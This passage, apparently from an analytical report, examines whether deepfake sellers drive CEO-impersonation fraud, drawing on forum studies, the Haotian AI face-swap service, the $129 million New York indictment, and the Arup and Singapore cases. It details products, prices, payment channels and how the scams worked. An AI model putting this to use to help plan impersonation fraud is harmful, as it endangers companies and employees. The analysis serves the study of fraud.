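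In the Dread study, Sundriyal and colleagues did search for "deepfake", "voice cloning" and the names of face-swapping programs. Of 373,024 posts and comments over eight years, at most 242 contained such terms. AI of any kind came up in only 0.30% of the material, and 62% of those mentions were in the hacking community. The communities devoted to exploiting banks and laundering money had eight such mentions between them.

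Across the nine communities combined, however, there were 20 times as many mentions of AI per month after ChatGPT's release as before it. A company that reported only that increase would have had an alarming headline, even though the people most directly involved with the money were barely discussing AI.

But Dread is a poor place to look for a trade in deepfakes. Sundriyal and colleagues excluded individual marketplaces' channels, where sellers would probably advertise, and their data end in the month NordStellar's surge period starts. Fraudsters may also avoid describing their methods on a forum.

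Sundriyal and colleagues also make an argument that favours NordStellar. They think new techniques appear first among hackers and people who trade methods, and reach those who carry out frauds much later, so monitoring early talk can give advance warning. The first mention of AI in the bank-fraud community came 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the first in the laundering community came after 27 months. If deepfakes followed the same timetable, the talk of early 2026 would lead to fraud between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so a lack of new fraud by now would prove nothing. However, the two delays rest on those eight mentions, and they measure how long each community took to start talking about AI rather than to commit crimes with it.

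Smaller studies also found more interest than use. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) analysed more than 160 forum conversations collected over seven months. According to Hughes and colleagues, it found many attempts to use or jailbreak mainstream AI tools but very little successful use of products made for criminals. An earlier review by Sophos found that many criminals were still focused on "business as usual" and used generative AI only for experiments, but AI has improved so much since then that the review is weak evidence about 2026.

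Ciancaglini and Sancho take a position between the sceptics and NordStellar. At the end of 2025, they predicted that criminal AI "won't explode in 2026, but it will get better", with deepfakes becoming cheaper and more convincing. They also write that faked voices and video have made CEO fraud more sophisticated. A threefold rise in posts doesn't refute their forecast of gradual improvement, because the forecast was about criminals' capabilities rather than how much people post about them.

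### Companies that count threats and sell protection

Most of the figures on the deepfake trade come from companies that sell protection against it. Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have "clear incentives to present small-scale experimental adoption as a major phenomenon". A company can act on that incentive without falsifying anything. If it tracks six kinds of crime, one will always be growing fastest, and that one makes the best headline. The company is also unlikely to issue a press release about a year in which little changed.

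Herley and Florêncio thought exaggeration did harm. They argued that when security companies repeat unverified claims of criminal riches, newcomers join in because they expect easy money. Most of these newcomers earn little, but their attempts force everyone else to pay for spam filters, customer support and extra security checks. By this logic, reports of a booming market in deepfakes could send would-be scammers looking for a seller.

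The usual reply, and a strong one, is that these companies have data nobody else has. Many security companies watch criminal channels every day, at a scale few universities could afford. Dupont and colleagues took the conversations they studied from a commercial threat-intelligence platform, and one of the three authors works for Flare, a company in that business. A rule against trusting vendors would therefore exclude some academic research too.

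A commercial interest also does not always lead to an alarming conclusion. Sophos and Trend Micro both sell security products, and both have played down parts of the threat from criminal AI. LexisNexis Risk Solutions sells fraud controls. Its report describes both a "fraud superstore" that customers should fear and criminals whom modern controls are defeating, and both messages help to sell the controls.

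Universities also like striking results. The University of Edinburgh announced the study by Hughes and colleagues with the message that cybercriminals "have been struggling to adopt AI in their work", which fits the study's findings up to 2025 better than the widespread use of AI coding tools it found in 2026. More importantly, outsiders can check the academic work. Other researchers can apply for access to the posts, and the paper lists the search terms and describes the sampling. NordStellar has released neither its posts nor its search terms, so readers can't check its classification.

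### NordStellar's reply

NordStellar defends its count by saying that "sustained high volume is a reliable indicator of market activity". A sensible argument for this is that people who advertise for months without finding a customer usually give up, so if the adverts keep coming, somebody is probably paying.

Sellers who cheat their buyers also keep advertising for as long as somebody pays them. Steady adverts may show that buyers are paying, but not that they receive a deepfake good enough to fool an employee. A post takes seconds to write, so even a seller with hardly any customers has little reason to stop.

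In 2025, NordStellar's count of ransomware posts fell by 9% while its count of ransomware cases rose by 45%, which is a partial test of whether post counts predict cases. Noreika said the number of cases had been on "an upward trajectory the whole year", according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *2025 Saw 45% Increase in Ransomware Attacks*.

How far the posts missed as a forecast depends on which count of attacks one uses. Campus Technology's *Encryptionless Extortion on the Rise as Ransomware Groups Shift Tactics* (2026) reports NordStellar's figures alongside those of Symantec, which found that gangs claimed 4,737 attacks in 2025, barely up from 4,701 the year before. When Symantec added cases in which criminals stole data without locking it, the total was 6,182, a rise of 23%. Comparitech's *Ransomware roundup* counted 7,419 attacks, with those on businesses up 35%. The 9% fall in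 posts was only a modest error against Symantec's narrower figure, but none of these counts fell. One year of data on one crime can't establish whether post counts predict attacks, and gangs may have moved their recruiting into private chats. If they did, the market stayed active while public talk declined, so the volume of posts didn't track it.

NordStellar could make a much better case with data it may already have. Monthly totals from a fixed set of sources would show whether the high volume was sustained or came from a few busy weeks. A count of distinct sellers, like Group-IB's, would keep repeated adverts from inflating the figure. The company could also sort a random sample of the posts by hand into offers, requests, news and complaints, and publish the proportions.

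To prove that sellers are actually trading, researchers could trace payments to their cryptocurrency wallets or, where the law allows it, buy and test the services, as the 2023 chatbot researchers did with some of the 212 services they found. The most convincing support for NordStellar's claim would be a record, across several categories and years, of rises in posts followed by rises in reported crime.

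## What deepfake sellers offer and who buys it

In spring 2026 the journalist Joseph Cox paid a seller called Haotian AI for deepfake software and tested it on a Microsoft Teams call, where it put his face on another man. 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’*, published that May, describes a double with Cox's stubble, grin and the bags under his eyes. The face stayed in place when the man pinched his cheek, covered his nose and stroked his chin.

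Some sellers do deliver, but Haotian's customers seem mostly to want the face of an attractive stranger. Impersonating a boss requires a likeness of one particular person, good enough to convince an employee who may know that person, and a bank account to receive the money. Sellers offer all of this, but they designed little of it for defrauding finance departments.

### Products and prices

The prices below come from Group-IB, which collected them from criminal forums and Telegram channels.

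| Product | What the buyer gets | Reported price | Use to a fake boss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned voice | New speech in a chosen person's voice | Under $10 a month | A phone call or voice message |
| Call-centre platform | Internet calling, scripts and synthetic voices in one program | $1,000–$3,000 | Little, as it suits mass calling |
| Made-to-order fake | A photo or recorded video | $10–$50 each | A message, but not a conversation |
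| Live face swapping | Software that changes the user's face during a video call | $1,000–$10,000 | A video call |
| Virtual camera | Software that feeds a fake into a call or identity check | Not given | Carries the face swap into the call |
| Fake documents and synthetic identities | A set of photos and papers for a false identity | $5–$15 | An account to receive the money |

The cheaper voice product lets a user with no technical skill adjust a clone's tone and pacing. The more expensive one is for fraud in bulk. In June 2025, Group-IB uncovered a platform that transcribed each call as it happened and suggested replies to the caller. These features help someone who calls strangers all day, but not someone planning one call to an accountant. English-speaking criminals were using the platform to take over accounts, particularly at cryptocurrency exchanges.

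For live face swapping, the price depends on how much support the buyer wants. DL News describes one of the cheaper offers, an advert for "face-changing services" at $200 found by the blockchain-analysis company Chainalysis, though that price may have been for a single job and not for the software. The buyer also needs a computer with a powerful graphics card. Recorded Future's *How Huione Marketplace Is Reshaping Global Fraud* notes that some sellers specify hardware that is under US sanctions but easy to get through informal dealers.

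The price of a short deepfake clip has hardly changed since 2020, which complicates the claim that deepfakes have become cheaper. Biometric Update's *Dark news from dark web* reports that a seller on a hacking forum was asking $20 for a minute of fraudulent video that year. A made-to-order fake now costs $10 to $50. But the quality has improved. The 2020 seller's sample, which put the actress Margot Robbie's face on another woman's head, was plainly unconvincing.

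Around the same time, a would-be buyer was offering $16,000 for deepfake work that included video and photo editing. Cox paid about $2,500 for a face that moved and reacted live. The two prices aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that prices have fallen most for fakes good enough to use.

### Haotian AI

Haotian AI presents itself as an ordinary technology company. *Deepfake-as-a-service* (2025), an investigation by the security company TEHTRIS, places it in Phnom Penh, Cambodia, where it had a storefront and offered to install its software in person. It also had a website but dealt with customers on Telegram, where Group-IB counted more than 11,000 subscribers to its channel. Frank on Fraud's *Haotian AI* quotes an advert in which the company claims to have "hundreds of programmers and dozens of servers".

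Besides the face swap, Haotian offered a voice-cloning module called Deep Voice and chatbots that could talk with many victims at once. TEHTRIS also found what looked like a sister brand, FaceWap AI, which sold similar products through the same payment service. A second brand would be useful if Telegram blocked the first.

Most of what is known about buying from Haotian comes from Cox. ChongLuaDao, a Vietnamese anti-scam group that helped him investigate, later published a translation of his article as *Discover the real-time deepfake software China is behind global scams* (2026). The software cost $1,998 a year, plus $498 for each custom face. Haotian's staff first wanted screenshots to prove that Cox's computer was powerful enough. A technician then installed everything remotely within minutes, and a support group on Telegram explained how to use the software with WhatsApp and Zoom. Cox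 sent some selfies, and a deepfake of his face was ready the same day. Haotian asks for only three to eight clear photos, and many executives have that many online.

The result depended heavily on who wore the face. Cox's features looked stretched and badly stuck on when the wearer was a man with a different build, sitting in a dim hotel room. A second man, whose face was shaped more like Cox's, looked good enough to fool people even over public Wi-Fi in a Starbucks, though the picture warped when he spread his fingers in front of his face. Haotian's staff said the software swaps only the facial features, so the wearer's face needs to be roughly the right shape.

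The software doesn't change hair or build, which is a bigger problem for someone impersonating a boss than for a romance scammer. A romance scammer can choose a face that suits the person on camera, and the victim has never met the character. The fake boss has to resemble a specific person whom the employee may have seen that morning.

Haotian took payment in Tether, a cryptocurrency that tracks the US dollar. According to TEHTRIS, buyers could send the money to Huione Guarantee, a Telegram marketplace that held it until they confirmed delivery. In *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Tom Robinson, co-founder of the blockchain-analysis company Elliptic, writes that such marketplaces also require a deposit from each merchant, which they can use to compensate a buyer who receives nothing. This partly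 answers the objection that criminal sellers cheat their buyers, since a seller who cheats could lose the deposit.

Cox gave Chainalysis the address of the wallet he had paid. The wallet had handled more than $253,000 since 6 January 2026, equal to about 127 one-year licences at the price he was quoted. Chainalysis traced more than $4 million in payments since October 2023 across all the Haotian wallets it knew of. Those wallets also transacted heavily with Huione's payments business, money launderers and other Chinese-language suppliers to scammers.

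Huxiu's *“崩老头”屹立在AI 风口之上* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, puts the number of buyers at nearly 2,000. That may be $4 million divided by $1,998. The real number could be much higher or lower, because some customers paid extra for custom faces or more support, while others paid less. In one advert that TEHTRIS saw, Haotian asked 1,280 Tether for a version it recommended for Zoom.

Even with 2,000 customers, Haotian was a small business by local standards. Robinson writes that Xinbi Guarantee, a rival of Huione's marketplace, handles $35 million a day. Haotian's traced income over two and a half years is about what Xinbi handles in three hours.

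In December 2025 the magazine WIRED published an article about Haotian and asked Telegram for comment. Haotian's official channel disappeared, but the company kept selling and updating its software. In April 2026 it announced a new product for passing identity checks that lets the customer control a fake face looking into the webcam. Haotian was still trading when 404 Media published its findings in May.

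### Which crimes the products serve

Deepfake sellers already supplied tools for the crime that Haotian's new product targeted. Between January and August 2025, Group-IB helped one lender find 8,065 attempts by loan applicants to pass its identity checks with deepfaked photos. Group-IB identified 5,702 fraudulent accounts but only 88 devices. If those devices made all the attempts, they averaged about 92 each, which suggests that a small number of fraudsters each made many attempts.

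In a larger case from June 2026, police in Jiaozhou, in China's Shandong province, broke up a group that had bought people's names, identity numbers and photos for less than $2 a person. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Netizens Face Escalating Cyber Threats as Fraudsters Deploy AI Face-Swapping* (2026), the group turned the photos into videos of people blinking and moving their heads, then fed the videos to social media apps through virtual cameras. The group allegedly registered and sold more than 80,000 accounts.

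Live face swapping sells mainly to people who run romance and investment scams. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* explains that AI appeals to them because such scams used to need trained staff who could talk to each victim for weeks in the victim's own language, which limited how many victims a network could handle. South China Morning Post's *Fake Dubai prince scam* (2026) describes fraudsters who use live face swapping to pose as the crown prince of Dubai. Open Measures' *‘Yahoo Boys’ Telegram Channels Adopt AI Tools and New Tactics* found romance scammers discussing face-swapping and voice-cloning tools.

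Payment records suggest the same kind of customer. In January, Burns Koven (2026) presented Chainalysis's figures to a US Senate committee in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*. Scams that had visibly paid Chinese AI sellers took an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for other scams. This doesn't prove that AI increased their takings, because a large operation can more easily afford the tools.

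In Chainalysis's data, scams with links to AI sellers had a median income of $4,838 a day, against $518 for the rest, and received an average of 35.1 payments a day, against 3.89. Both figures are about nine times as high, so the typical payment was probably about the same size, and the sellers' customers earned more by collecting from more people. Fake-boss scams instead depend on one or a few very large transfers. However, Chainalysis tracks only cryptocurrency, and companies usually pay by bank transfer, so its data would miss most of what fake-boss scammers steal.

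There is much less evidence that sellers cater to scammers who pose as bosses. TEHTRIS says the uses of the Deep Voice module include posing as a manager to request an urgent transfer, posing as a relative, and passing a bank's voice check. One picture that Haotian's support staff sent Cox showed a video call with the logo of the Washington, DC, police. A fake police officer relies on authority much as a fake boss does. But the police there told 404 Media that they had received no reports of scammers using deepfakes, although they had warned the public about impostors on video calls.

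None of these investigations breaks down sales by crime, so any estimate of the share used to impersonate executives is rough. When investigators could tell what customers were doing, it was nearly always passing identity checks, taking over accounts or running romance and investment scams. Executive impersonation appears mainly as a possible use of the tools. This fits with what Hughes and colleagues found, that forum talk of deepfake fraud against businesses was largely speculative. A reasonable guess is that people planning to impersonate executives account for less than a tenth of the trade, and possibly far less.

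If NordStellar's posts had the same mix, fewer than 93 of the 924 would concern fake bosses, or about four a week. This guess would be too low if gangs that target companies buy privately, but a count of public posts wouldn't include those purchases.

Even if only a small share of customers target companies, they could do a lot of damage. If Haotian had 2,000 customers and one in a hundred targeted companies, 20 gangs would have a working live face swap to use against them. The software costs so little compared with what a company might transfer that a gang could fail many times and still profit.

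### Whether criminals need a seller

Fake-boss scammers may not need this market. Voice cloning is legal and has many honest uses, and Group-IB's experiment with a journalist's voice used a public platform. Biometric Update's *Deepfake-as-a-Service revolutionizing biometrics spoofing and identity fraud* notes that criminals often make synthetic voices with legitimate tools. Burns Koven told the Senate committee that many scammers buy their AI tools through traditional payment channels. Someone who subscribes to an ordinary voice service with a bank card has no reason to post about it on a dark-web forum.

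Face swapping is also available for free. The security company GetReal Security let 404 Media install Haotian's software on one of its machines, and the company's Tom Cross found several popular AI libraries in the files. One was Inswapper, a face-swapping model that the company InsightFace releases free for research. InsightFace said criminal use breaks its licence terms, but admitted that it can't control what anonymous users do with published code.

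Haotian's customers were therefore paying about $2,000 a year for software that was largely free. The investigation concluded that the product's real value was "its sophisticated technical support", as quoted in beSpacific's *Inside the Chinese Realtime Deepfake Software Powering Scams Around the World*. This is good evidence for one step in NordStellar's case, that people who couldn't or didn't want to set up the free software were willing to pay someone to do it for them.

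Larger operations have other choices, so losing one seller would only inconvenience them. Scam compounds are guarded sites in Southeast Asia where gangs force trafficked workers to defraud people online. ChongLuaDao told 404 Media that the compounds use free software, their own programs and outside contractors.

A cloned voice on the telephone is probably the easiest product to use for impersonating a boss. It needs no gaming computer, good lighting or stand-in with the right shape of face, and it costs less than $10 a month. It is also the product criminals least need a dark-web seller for, so fake-boss calls could become much more common without adding many posts to NordStellar's count.

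### Action against sellers and their markets

The clearest success against a seller involved fake documents rather than faces or voices. A site called OnlyFake sold realistic AI-generated pictures of passports and driving licences for small cryptocurrency payments. 404 Media exposed it in February 2024. US prosecutors later charged its Ukrainian creator, Yurii Nazarenko, who pleaded guilty.

Sellers of face-swapping software are harder to prosecute because the software is legal. Erin West, a former prosecutor who now runs an anti-scam organisation, told 404 Media that prosecutors would have to prove that the seller knew its customers were running scams or deliberately ignored it. Haotian might struggle to claim ignorance, because its instructions include a police logo and it sells a product for passing identity checks.

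Governments have focused on the marketplaces. Huione Guarantee was the largest, with at least $31 billion in transactions since 2021, compared with $216 million for Silk Road, the best-known drug market of the early dark web. Most of the money that passed through Huione had nothing to do with deepfakes. Thousands of merchants sold stolen data, money-laundering services and electrified shackles for holding trafficked workers, while only dozens offered generative AI.

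In May 2025 FinCEN moved to cut Huione's parent company off from the US financial system. Telegram then banned thousands of the marketplace's channels, and Huione announced it was closing. Its merchants moved to Tudou Guarantee, a rival in which Huione owned a 30% stake. CryptoSlate's *Dark market activity on Telegram persists despite $27B Huione ban* reports that by late June Tudou's users had more than doubled and it was taking in as much money as Huione had before the ban.

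Tudou handled $14.6 billion before it closed in early 2026 under pressure from Chinese police. That April, Huione's chairman, Li Xiong, was extradited to China. Business moved to Xinbi, which had lost its Telegram channels in May 2025 and opened new ones. The UK sanctioned Xinbi in March 2026, but Telegram has let it stay, arguing that such markets help Chinese users get around limits on moving money abroad. Robinson writes that dozens of similar marketplaces are ready to replace Xinbi if it closes.

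The trade as a whole therefore recovered within weeks, and individual sellers may hardly have noticed. Burns Koven said that Huione's vendors carried on "largely uninterrupted" because most advertise on several platforms at once. The wider business is also still growing. A July 2026 UN assessment, covered by Fortune (2026), lists live deepfake video and voice calls among the tools of a shared "criminal service infrastructure". It also found that crackdowns push scam centres offshore and underground.

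Haotian's channel disappeared in December 2025 and Tudou closed early in 2026, just as NordStellar's five-month period was beginning. These closures may partly explain the rise NordStellar reported, since displaced sellers have to advertise again elsewhere.

That explanation works only if NordStellar monitors the Chinese-language channels where these sellers advertise, but it probably sees little of them. National Technology News' *Telegram increasingly used by gangs in Southeast Asia, warns UN* reported in 2024 that more than ten deepfake software vendors were working with fraudsters in the region or hoping to. Ten sellers each posting once a day would have produced about 1,500 posts in five months, far more than NordStellar's worldwide total of 924. The company may have missed much of the busiest market for live face swapping.

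That market was already growing quickly in 2024, a year for which NordStellar gives no deepfake figure. UNODC (2024), the UN's drugs and crime office, found that mentions of deepfake content aimed at criminal groups in Southeast Asia rose by more than 600% in the first half of that year. If mentions in NordStellar's sources followed the same pattern, they could have been high in 2024, and the 2026 rise would then be partly a recovery toward that level.

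## What the deepfake does in a fake-boss scam

In a fake-boss scam, criminals have to convince an employee that the boss is making the request, that the payment is legitimate and that nobody else should hear about it. They then have to move the money before a bank can stop it. A deepfake mainly helps them impersonate the boss, which criminals had already done for years with emails, phone calls and, in one case, a silicone mask.

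### The $129 million indictment

In the recent case that best fits NordStellar's warning, prosecutors in New York accuse Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit of helping to steal more than $129 million from companies by impersonating chief executives and lawyers. They unsealed the indictment on 5 November 2026. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs, defrauding companies* (2026) dates the alleged scheme from July 2024 to February 2026.

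No court had tested these allegations when prosecutors announced them. Police had arrested Soall and Hazan in Spain and Sheetrit in the United Kingdom between June and September, and US requests to extradite all three were pending. Lawyers for Soall and Sheetrit did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to the Associated Press's *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026).

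The U.S. Department of Justice's press release, *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. The term usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities, which copying a voice doesn't require. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to replace "AI" with "SI" or "superintelligence". The wording therefore doesn't indicate how advanced the defendants' tools were.

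The alleged scheme began with an email, often sent to a company's accounting department in the chief executive's name, asking for help with a confidential transaction. According to *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026), some messages went through electronic signature services such as DocuSign. In October 2024, an employee of a New York investment firm received a message that said, "We need to bring you into a deal we're working on." It said the other companies required a nondisclosure agreement. The employee later authorised a payment of $2.85 million, but the firm's operations staff stopped it.

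The nondisclosure agreement makes the deal more believable because real acquisitions often involve one. It also gives the employee a respectable reason not to ask a colleague about it.

After the email, the group called the employee by phone or video, allegedly using AI to mimic the chief executive's voice and sometimes face. The "chief executive" told the employee to contact a second impostor, who posed as a lawyer at a large international firm working on the same deal. The fake lawyer, not the fake chief executive, then told the employee where to wire the money, according to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026).

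Prosecutors say that Soall mainly played British lawyers and kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call", which included lines to persuade employees not to discuss the matter with colleagues. Greig (2026), in *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI*, writes that the group also used AI to look and sound like the lawyers. That was probably less important than faking the boss, since an accountant is unlikely to know the voice of a lawyer at an outside firm. Anyone who sounded like a lawyer could have played the part, and the script helped with that.

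The money went to accounts in Austria, Greece, Portugal, Slovakia, Spain, China, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. The group then allegedly converted it into cryptocurrency. Prosecutors say that Hazan and Sheetrit laundered the proceeds, and that Hazan boasted of laundering more than $400 million in the past three years. (Greig gives the period as "since 1994", but Bot Mutiny and Edelson both report that 1994 is when Hazan claimed to have started.) If the boast is true, at least two thirds of that money came from outside this scheme. The laundering would then have been an existing business that a gang could use with or without deepfakes.

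Prosecutors itemise the losses of six victims:

| Victim | Alleged loss |
|---|---|
| Financial technology company, United Kingdom | $11,578,474 |
| Pet food company, Florida | $5,242,747 |
| Hospital system, Missouri | $4,829,580 |
| Mutual fund company, Massachusetts | $4,639,918 |
| Hospital system, California | $2,968,497 |
| Bank, Rhode Island | $2,684,580 |

These add up to about $31.9 million, a quarter of the alleged total, and average $5.3 million each. If the other victims lost similar amounts, there were about 24 victims in all.

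That is a small number compared with the thousands of companies the group allegedly targeted. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, roughly one in 80 paid. The estimate is rough because the six victims may not be typical. Most of the companies may also have ignored the first email and never heard a cloned voice, so the figure can't show how often the voice worked. It does suggest that, even with AI, the group still had to approach many companies to find a few that would pay.

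### What the case doesn't show

Prosecutors have not said publicly which tools the group used or how the imitation worked, as Bot Mutiny points out. They also do not say in the release whether anyone has recovered any of the money. Nothing in it suggests that the defendants rented a deepfake service or bought anything on the dark web. They could have, since Haotian AI was already taking payments when the alleged scheme began, but they could equally have used an ordinary voice-cloning subscription.

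A trial may not settle this, because the three men are charged with wire fraud, aggravated identity theft, money laundering and conspiracy, none of which requires proof that anyone used AI. Someone who stole the money by impersonating the same executives without AI could face the same charges.

The dates also make the case a poor match for NordStellar's figures. Eighteen of the scheme's 20 months fell before January 2026, when the company's surge period starts. Throughout 2025, while the group was allegedly stealing millions, NordStellar counted only about 55 posts a month on deepfake services. If prosecutors prove it, the indictment is good evidence that criminals can make a great deal of money with faked executives, but it is no evidence that the rise in posts led more of them to do so. If anything, it shows that a very costly fraud can run for a year and a half while public talk about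 the tools stays low.

### Arup's video call

The best-known deepfake fraud against a company took place in January 2024. An employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the firm's finance chief in the United Kingdom. It mentioned a secret transaction, and the employee suspected phishing. The employee then joined a video conference, saw and heard what looked like the finance chief and other colleagues, and dropped the suspicion. The employee made 15 transfers to five Hong Kong bank accounts, totaling HK$200 million, or about $25 million, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

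Hong Kong police made the case public that February without naming the company, and Arup identified itself in May. Police had announced no arrests by then.

The police said the criminals had downloaded existing videos of the executives and used AI to add false voices. The people on screen asked the employee for a self-introduction, gave instructions and ended the meeting abruptly, but did not really converse with the employee. The criminals then carried on mostly by message. This was much simpler than many early accounts suggested, in which a group of deepfakes talked with the victim.

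According to that account, the criminals needed recordings and a pretext for cutting the meeting short. They didn't need live face swapping, the most expensive product that deepfake sellers offer. The employee never had a chance to ask a question, so the criminals were able to take $25 million with a fake that couldn't have answered even a simple one.

Arup is nevertheless the clearest evidence that a deepfake can make the difference. The employee doubted the written message and believed the call. Without the video, the fraud might well have ended with an unanswered message. But the criminals still had to know whom to approach and which executives that person would obey, and they had accounts ready to receive 15 payments. Arup said that nobody had broken into its systems, and its chief information officer later called the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering". (Social engineering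 means manipulating people rather than computers.)

### The money recovered in Singapore

A similar fraud in Singapore in March 2025 ended better. A criminal posing as a multinational company's chief financial officer contacted its finance director on WhatsApp and arranged a Zoom call. Singapore police said deepfakes of the chief executive and other senior people appeared on the call. The finance director then sent more than $499,000 from the company's account.

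The criminals asked for another $1.4 million, which made the finance director suspicious. By then the first payment had gone to Hong Kong. Singapore's Anti-Scam Centre worked with the bank and with its counterpart in the Hong Kong police, and they secured the full amount within days.

The deepfake was convincing in both cities, so timing better explains the different outcomes. In Singapore, the second request prompted a report while the money was still in a bank account, whereas Arup's employee had made all 15 transfers before discovering the fraud. Keeping the stolen money depends at least as much on laundering it well as on a convincing deepfake of the boss. The group in the New York case allegedly moved its takings into cryptocurrency, where a bank can't recover them by reversing a transfer.

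### Fake bosses before deepfakes

Gilbert Chikli, a French-Israeli fraudster, is often credited with inventing the telephone version of the scam. In 2005 he called the manager of a Paris branch of La Banque Postale, a French bank, and pretended to be its chairman. He told her that a secret agent would contact her about an investigation into terrorist financing, then played the agent too. The manager took a suitcase containing €358,000 in cash to a café and handed it over in the toilets. A French court convicted Chikli in his absence in 2015, when he was living in Israel.

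Chikli's scam closely resembles the one alleged in the New York indictment. In both, someone posing as the boss introduces an outside authority, who explains why the matter is secret and gives the instructions. Chikli used an agent, while the New York defendants allegedly used lawyers. The second character is useful because the victim doesn't know how this person is supposed to sound, and because two people who tell the same story are more convincing than one.

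Chikli later took part in a fraud that used video. From 2015, he and his accomplices posed as Jean-Yves Le Drian, then France's defence minister, and called wealthy people and public figures around the world. They said France needed money to free hostages but couldn't officially pay a ransom. When a target wanted to see the minister, a gang member appeared on Skype in a silicone mask, in a dimly lit imitation of Le Drian's office. The gang took more than €50 million from a handful of victims, and a Paris court convicted Chikli in 2020.

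The mask did what a face swap does now, and it had similar weaknesses. It needed poor lighting, a short call and a victim who didn't know the real person well. The gang also needed someone bold enough to wear it. Few of the gang's targets paid, which again suggests that these frauds depend on many attempts to succeed.

A more recent case involved a French-Israeli gang that Europol and police in several countries broke up in 2022 and 2023. In December 2021, its members posed as lawyers for a well-known accounting firm and won the trust of the finance chief of a Paris property developer. They then asked for urgent, confidential transfers, and within days the company sent them about €38 million. The gang moved the money through several European countries to China and then Israel. Europol did not mention a faked voice or face in its account of the case.

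Some fake-boss scams have worked by email alone. In 2018 the Dutch branch of the cinema chain Pathé lost about €19 million after its managers received emails about a secret acquisition in Dubai, sent in the name of the French parent company's chief executive.

The property developer's loss was worth over $40 million at the time, far more than Arup's and more than three times the largest loss that prosecutors in New York list. A very large fraud therefore doesn't require a deepfake. But these cases became famous because they succeeded, and nobody has a comparable record of the calls that failed because the voice was wrong. So the old cases can't show how many more victims Chikli would have had with a perfect copy of each boss's voice.

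### What the fake adds to the other parts

The table breaks the scam into its parts and compares the alleged New York scheme with the older frauds.

| Part | Alleged $129 million scheme | Frauds without deepfakes | What a deepfake adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the right employee | Staff who could send large sums | A branch manager, a finance chief | Nothing |
| Posing as the boss | Email, then a call with a faked voice and sometimes face | Email, an actor on the phone, a mask | A voice or face the employee recognises |
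| A second authority | Lawyers with a script | A secret agent, lawyers | Little, if the employee has never met the person |
| A reason for secrecy | A confidential deal and a nondisclosure agreement | Terrorist financing, hostages, an acquisition | Nothing |
| Keeping the money | Accounts in nine countries, then cryptocurrency | Cash, or accounts in several countries | Sometimes a false identity for opening an account |

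Most of the fraud is thus old. The deepfake matters in one row out of five, but the fraud fails if any part fails, so counting rows doesn't measure the deepfake's contribution. That depends on how many employees would have refused to pay without the fake.

Suppose 100 employees believe the first email enough to reply. Half go ahead on the lawyer's word, and the other half want to hear from the boss first. The gang can satisfy 10 of these 50 doubters with excuses about a bad connection, or 30 with a cloned voice, so the clone raises the number of victims from 60 to 80. The gang may have used the clone on all 80, but only 20 of them would have refused without it.

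Now suppose that 90 of the 100 want to hear from the boss, and that the excuses and the clone work on the same proportions as before. The gang would have 28 victims without the clone and 64 with it, so more than half of the frauds would depend on it. These numbers are invented, and no study has measured the real ones, but they illustrate why the clone could matter much more at a company where people insist on a call than at one where they act on emails. The companies most exposed to voice cloning are those that already had a sensible habit of checking requests but relied on recognising a voice.

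A deepfake also replaces a rare talent. Chikli was an unusually persuasive performer, but he could play only the parts that his voice and languages allowed. Voice cloning lets one gang imitate executives of any age, sex or accent. That could explain how a single group targeted thousands of companies in several countries, and it is the best argument that cheap deepfakes will bring in new criminals. But someone still has to hold a conversation in the cloned voice without hesitating over an unexpected question, and Soall's script suggests that performing was still a large part of the work.

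Not every "deepfake" reported in these cases is proven. Victims of a phone scam rarely have a recording, so they may mistake a good impressionist for a voice clone, or the reverse.

### Voice or video

Criminals appear to use faked voices more often than faked video. In the New York case, the Associated Press and Edelson describe faked voices as the usual method and faked faces as an occasional addition. In a survey of 302 security leaders by the research firm Gartner, published in September 2025, 44% reported deepfaked audio calls to their employees and 36% reported deepfaked video calls. The gap is modest, and the survey covered attempts of every kind, not just fake bosses.

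Scammers also faked voices before they faked video. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that the head of a British energy company had sent €220,000 to a supposed supplier after a call from someone who sounded like the chief executive of its German parent. He thought he recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice. The company's insurer, Euler Hermes, attributed the voice to AI software, but investigators had not identified a suspect.

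In early 2020 a branch manager of a Japanese company in Hong Kong took a call and recognised the voice as that of a director of the parent business. The caller said the company was about to make an acquisition, which a lawyer would coordinate. Emails from the "director" and the "lawyer" confirmed the story, and the manager began making transfers that totalled $35 million. Forbes found the case in a US court filing, in which investigators from the United Arab Emirates said the criminals had cloned the director's voice. The scheme had nearly every element of the one described in the New York indictment, more than four years before the crimes alleged there began.

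The preference for voice makes sense because a phone line hides flaws in the sound, and nobody finds it strange when a busy executive calls without video. A video call gives the employee more flaws to notice, and live face swapping is expensive and difficult. Criminals can use recordings instead, as they did at Arup, but a recording can't respond. Video is probably most worth the trouble when an employee already has doubts or when the criminals want several familiar colleagues to seem to agree.

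## How much of the money lost involves AI

Victims told the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) that they lost $3.047 billion to business email compromise (BEC) in 2025. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for just over $30 million of that, or about 1%. Both figures come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, the first edition to separate complaints that refer to AI.

The real share is probably higher, and may be much higher if it includes every fraud in which a chatbot helped write the email. The available evidence suggests that faked voices and faces account for a few per cent of BEC losses. Security companies publish far larger figures, but most of these don't measure money stolen by people posing as bosses.

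### The FBI's figures

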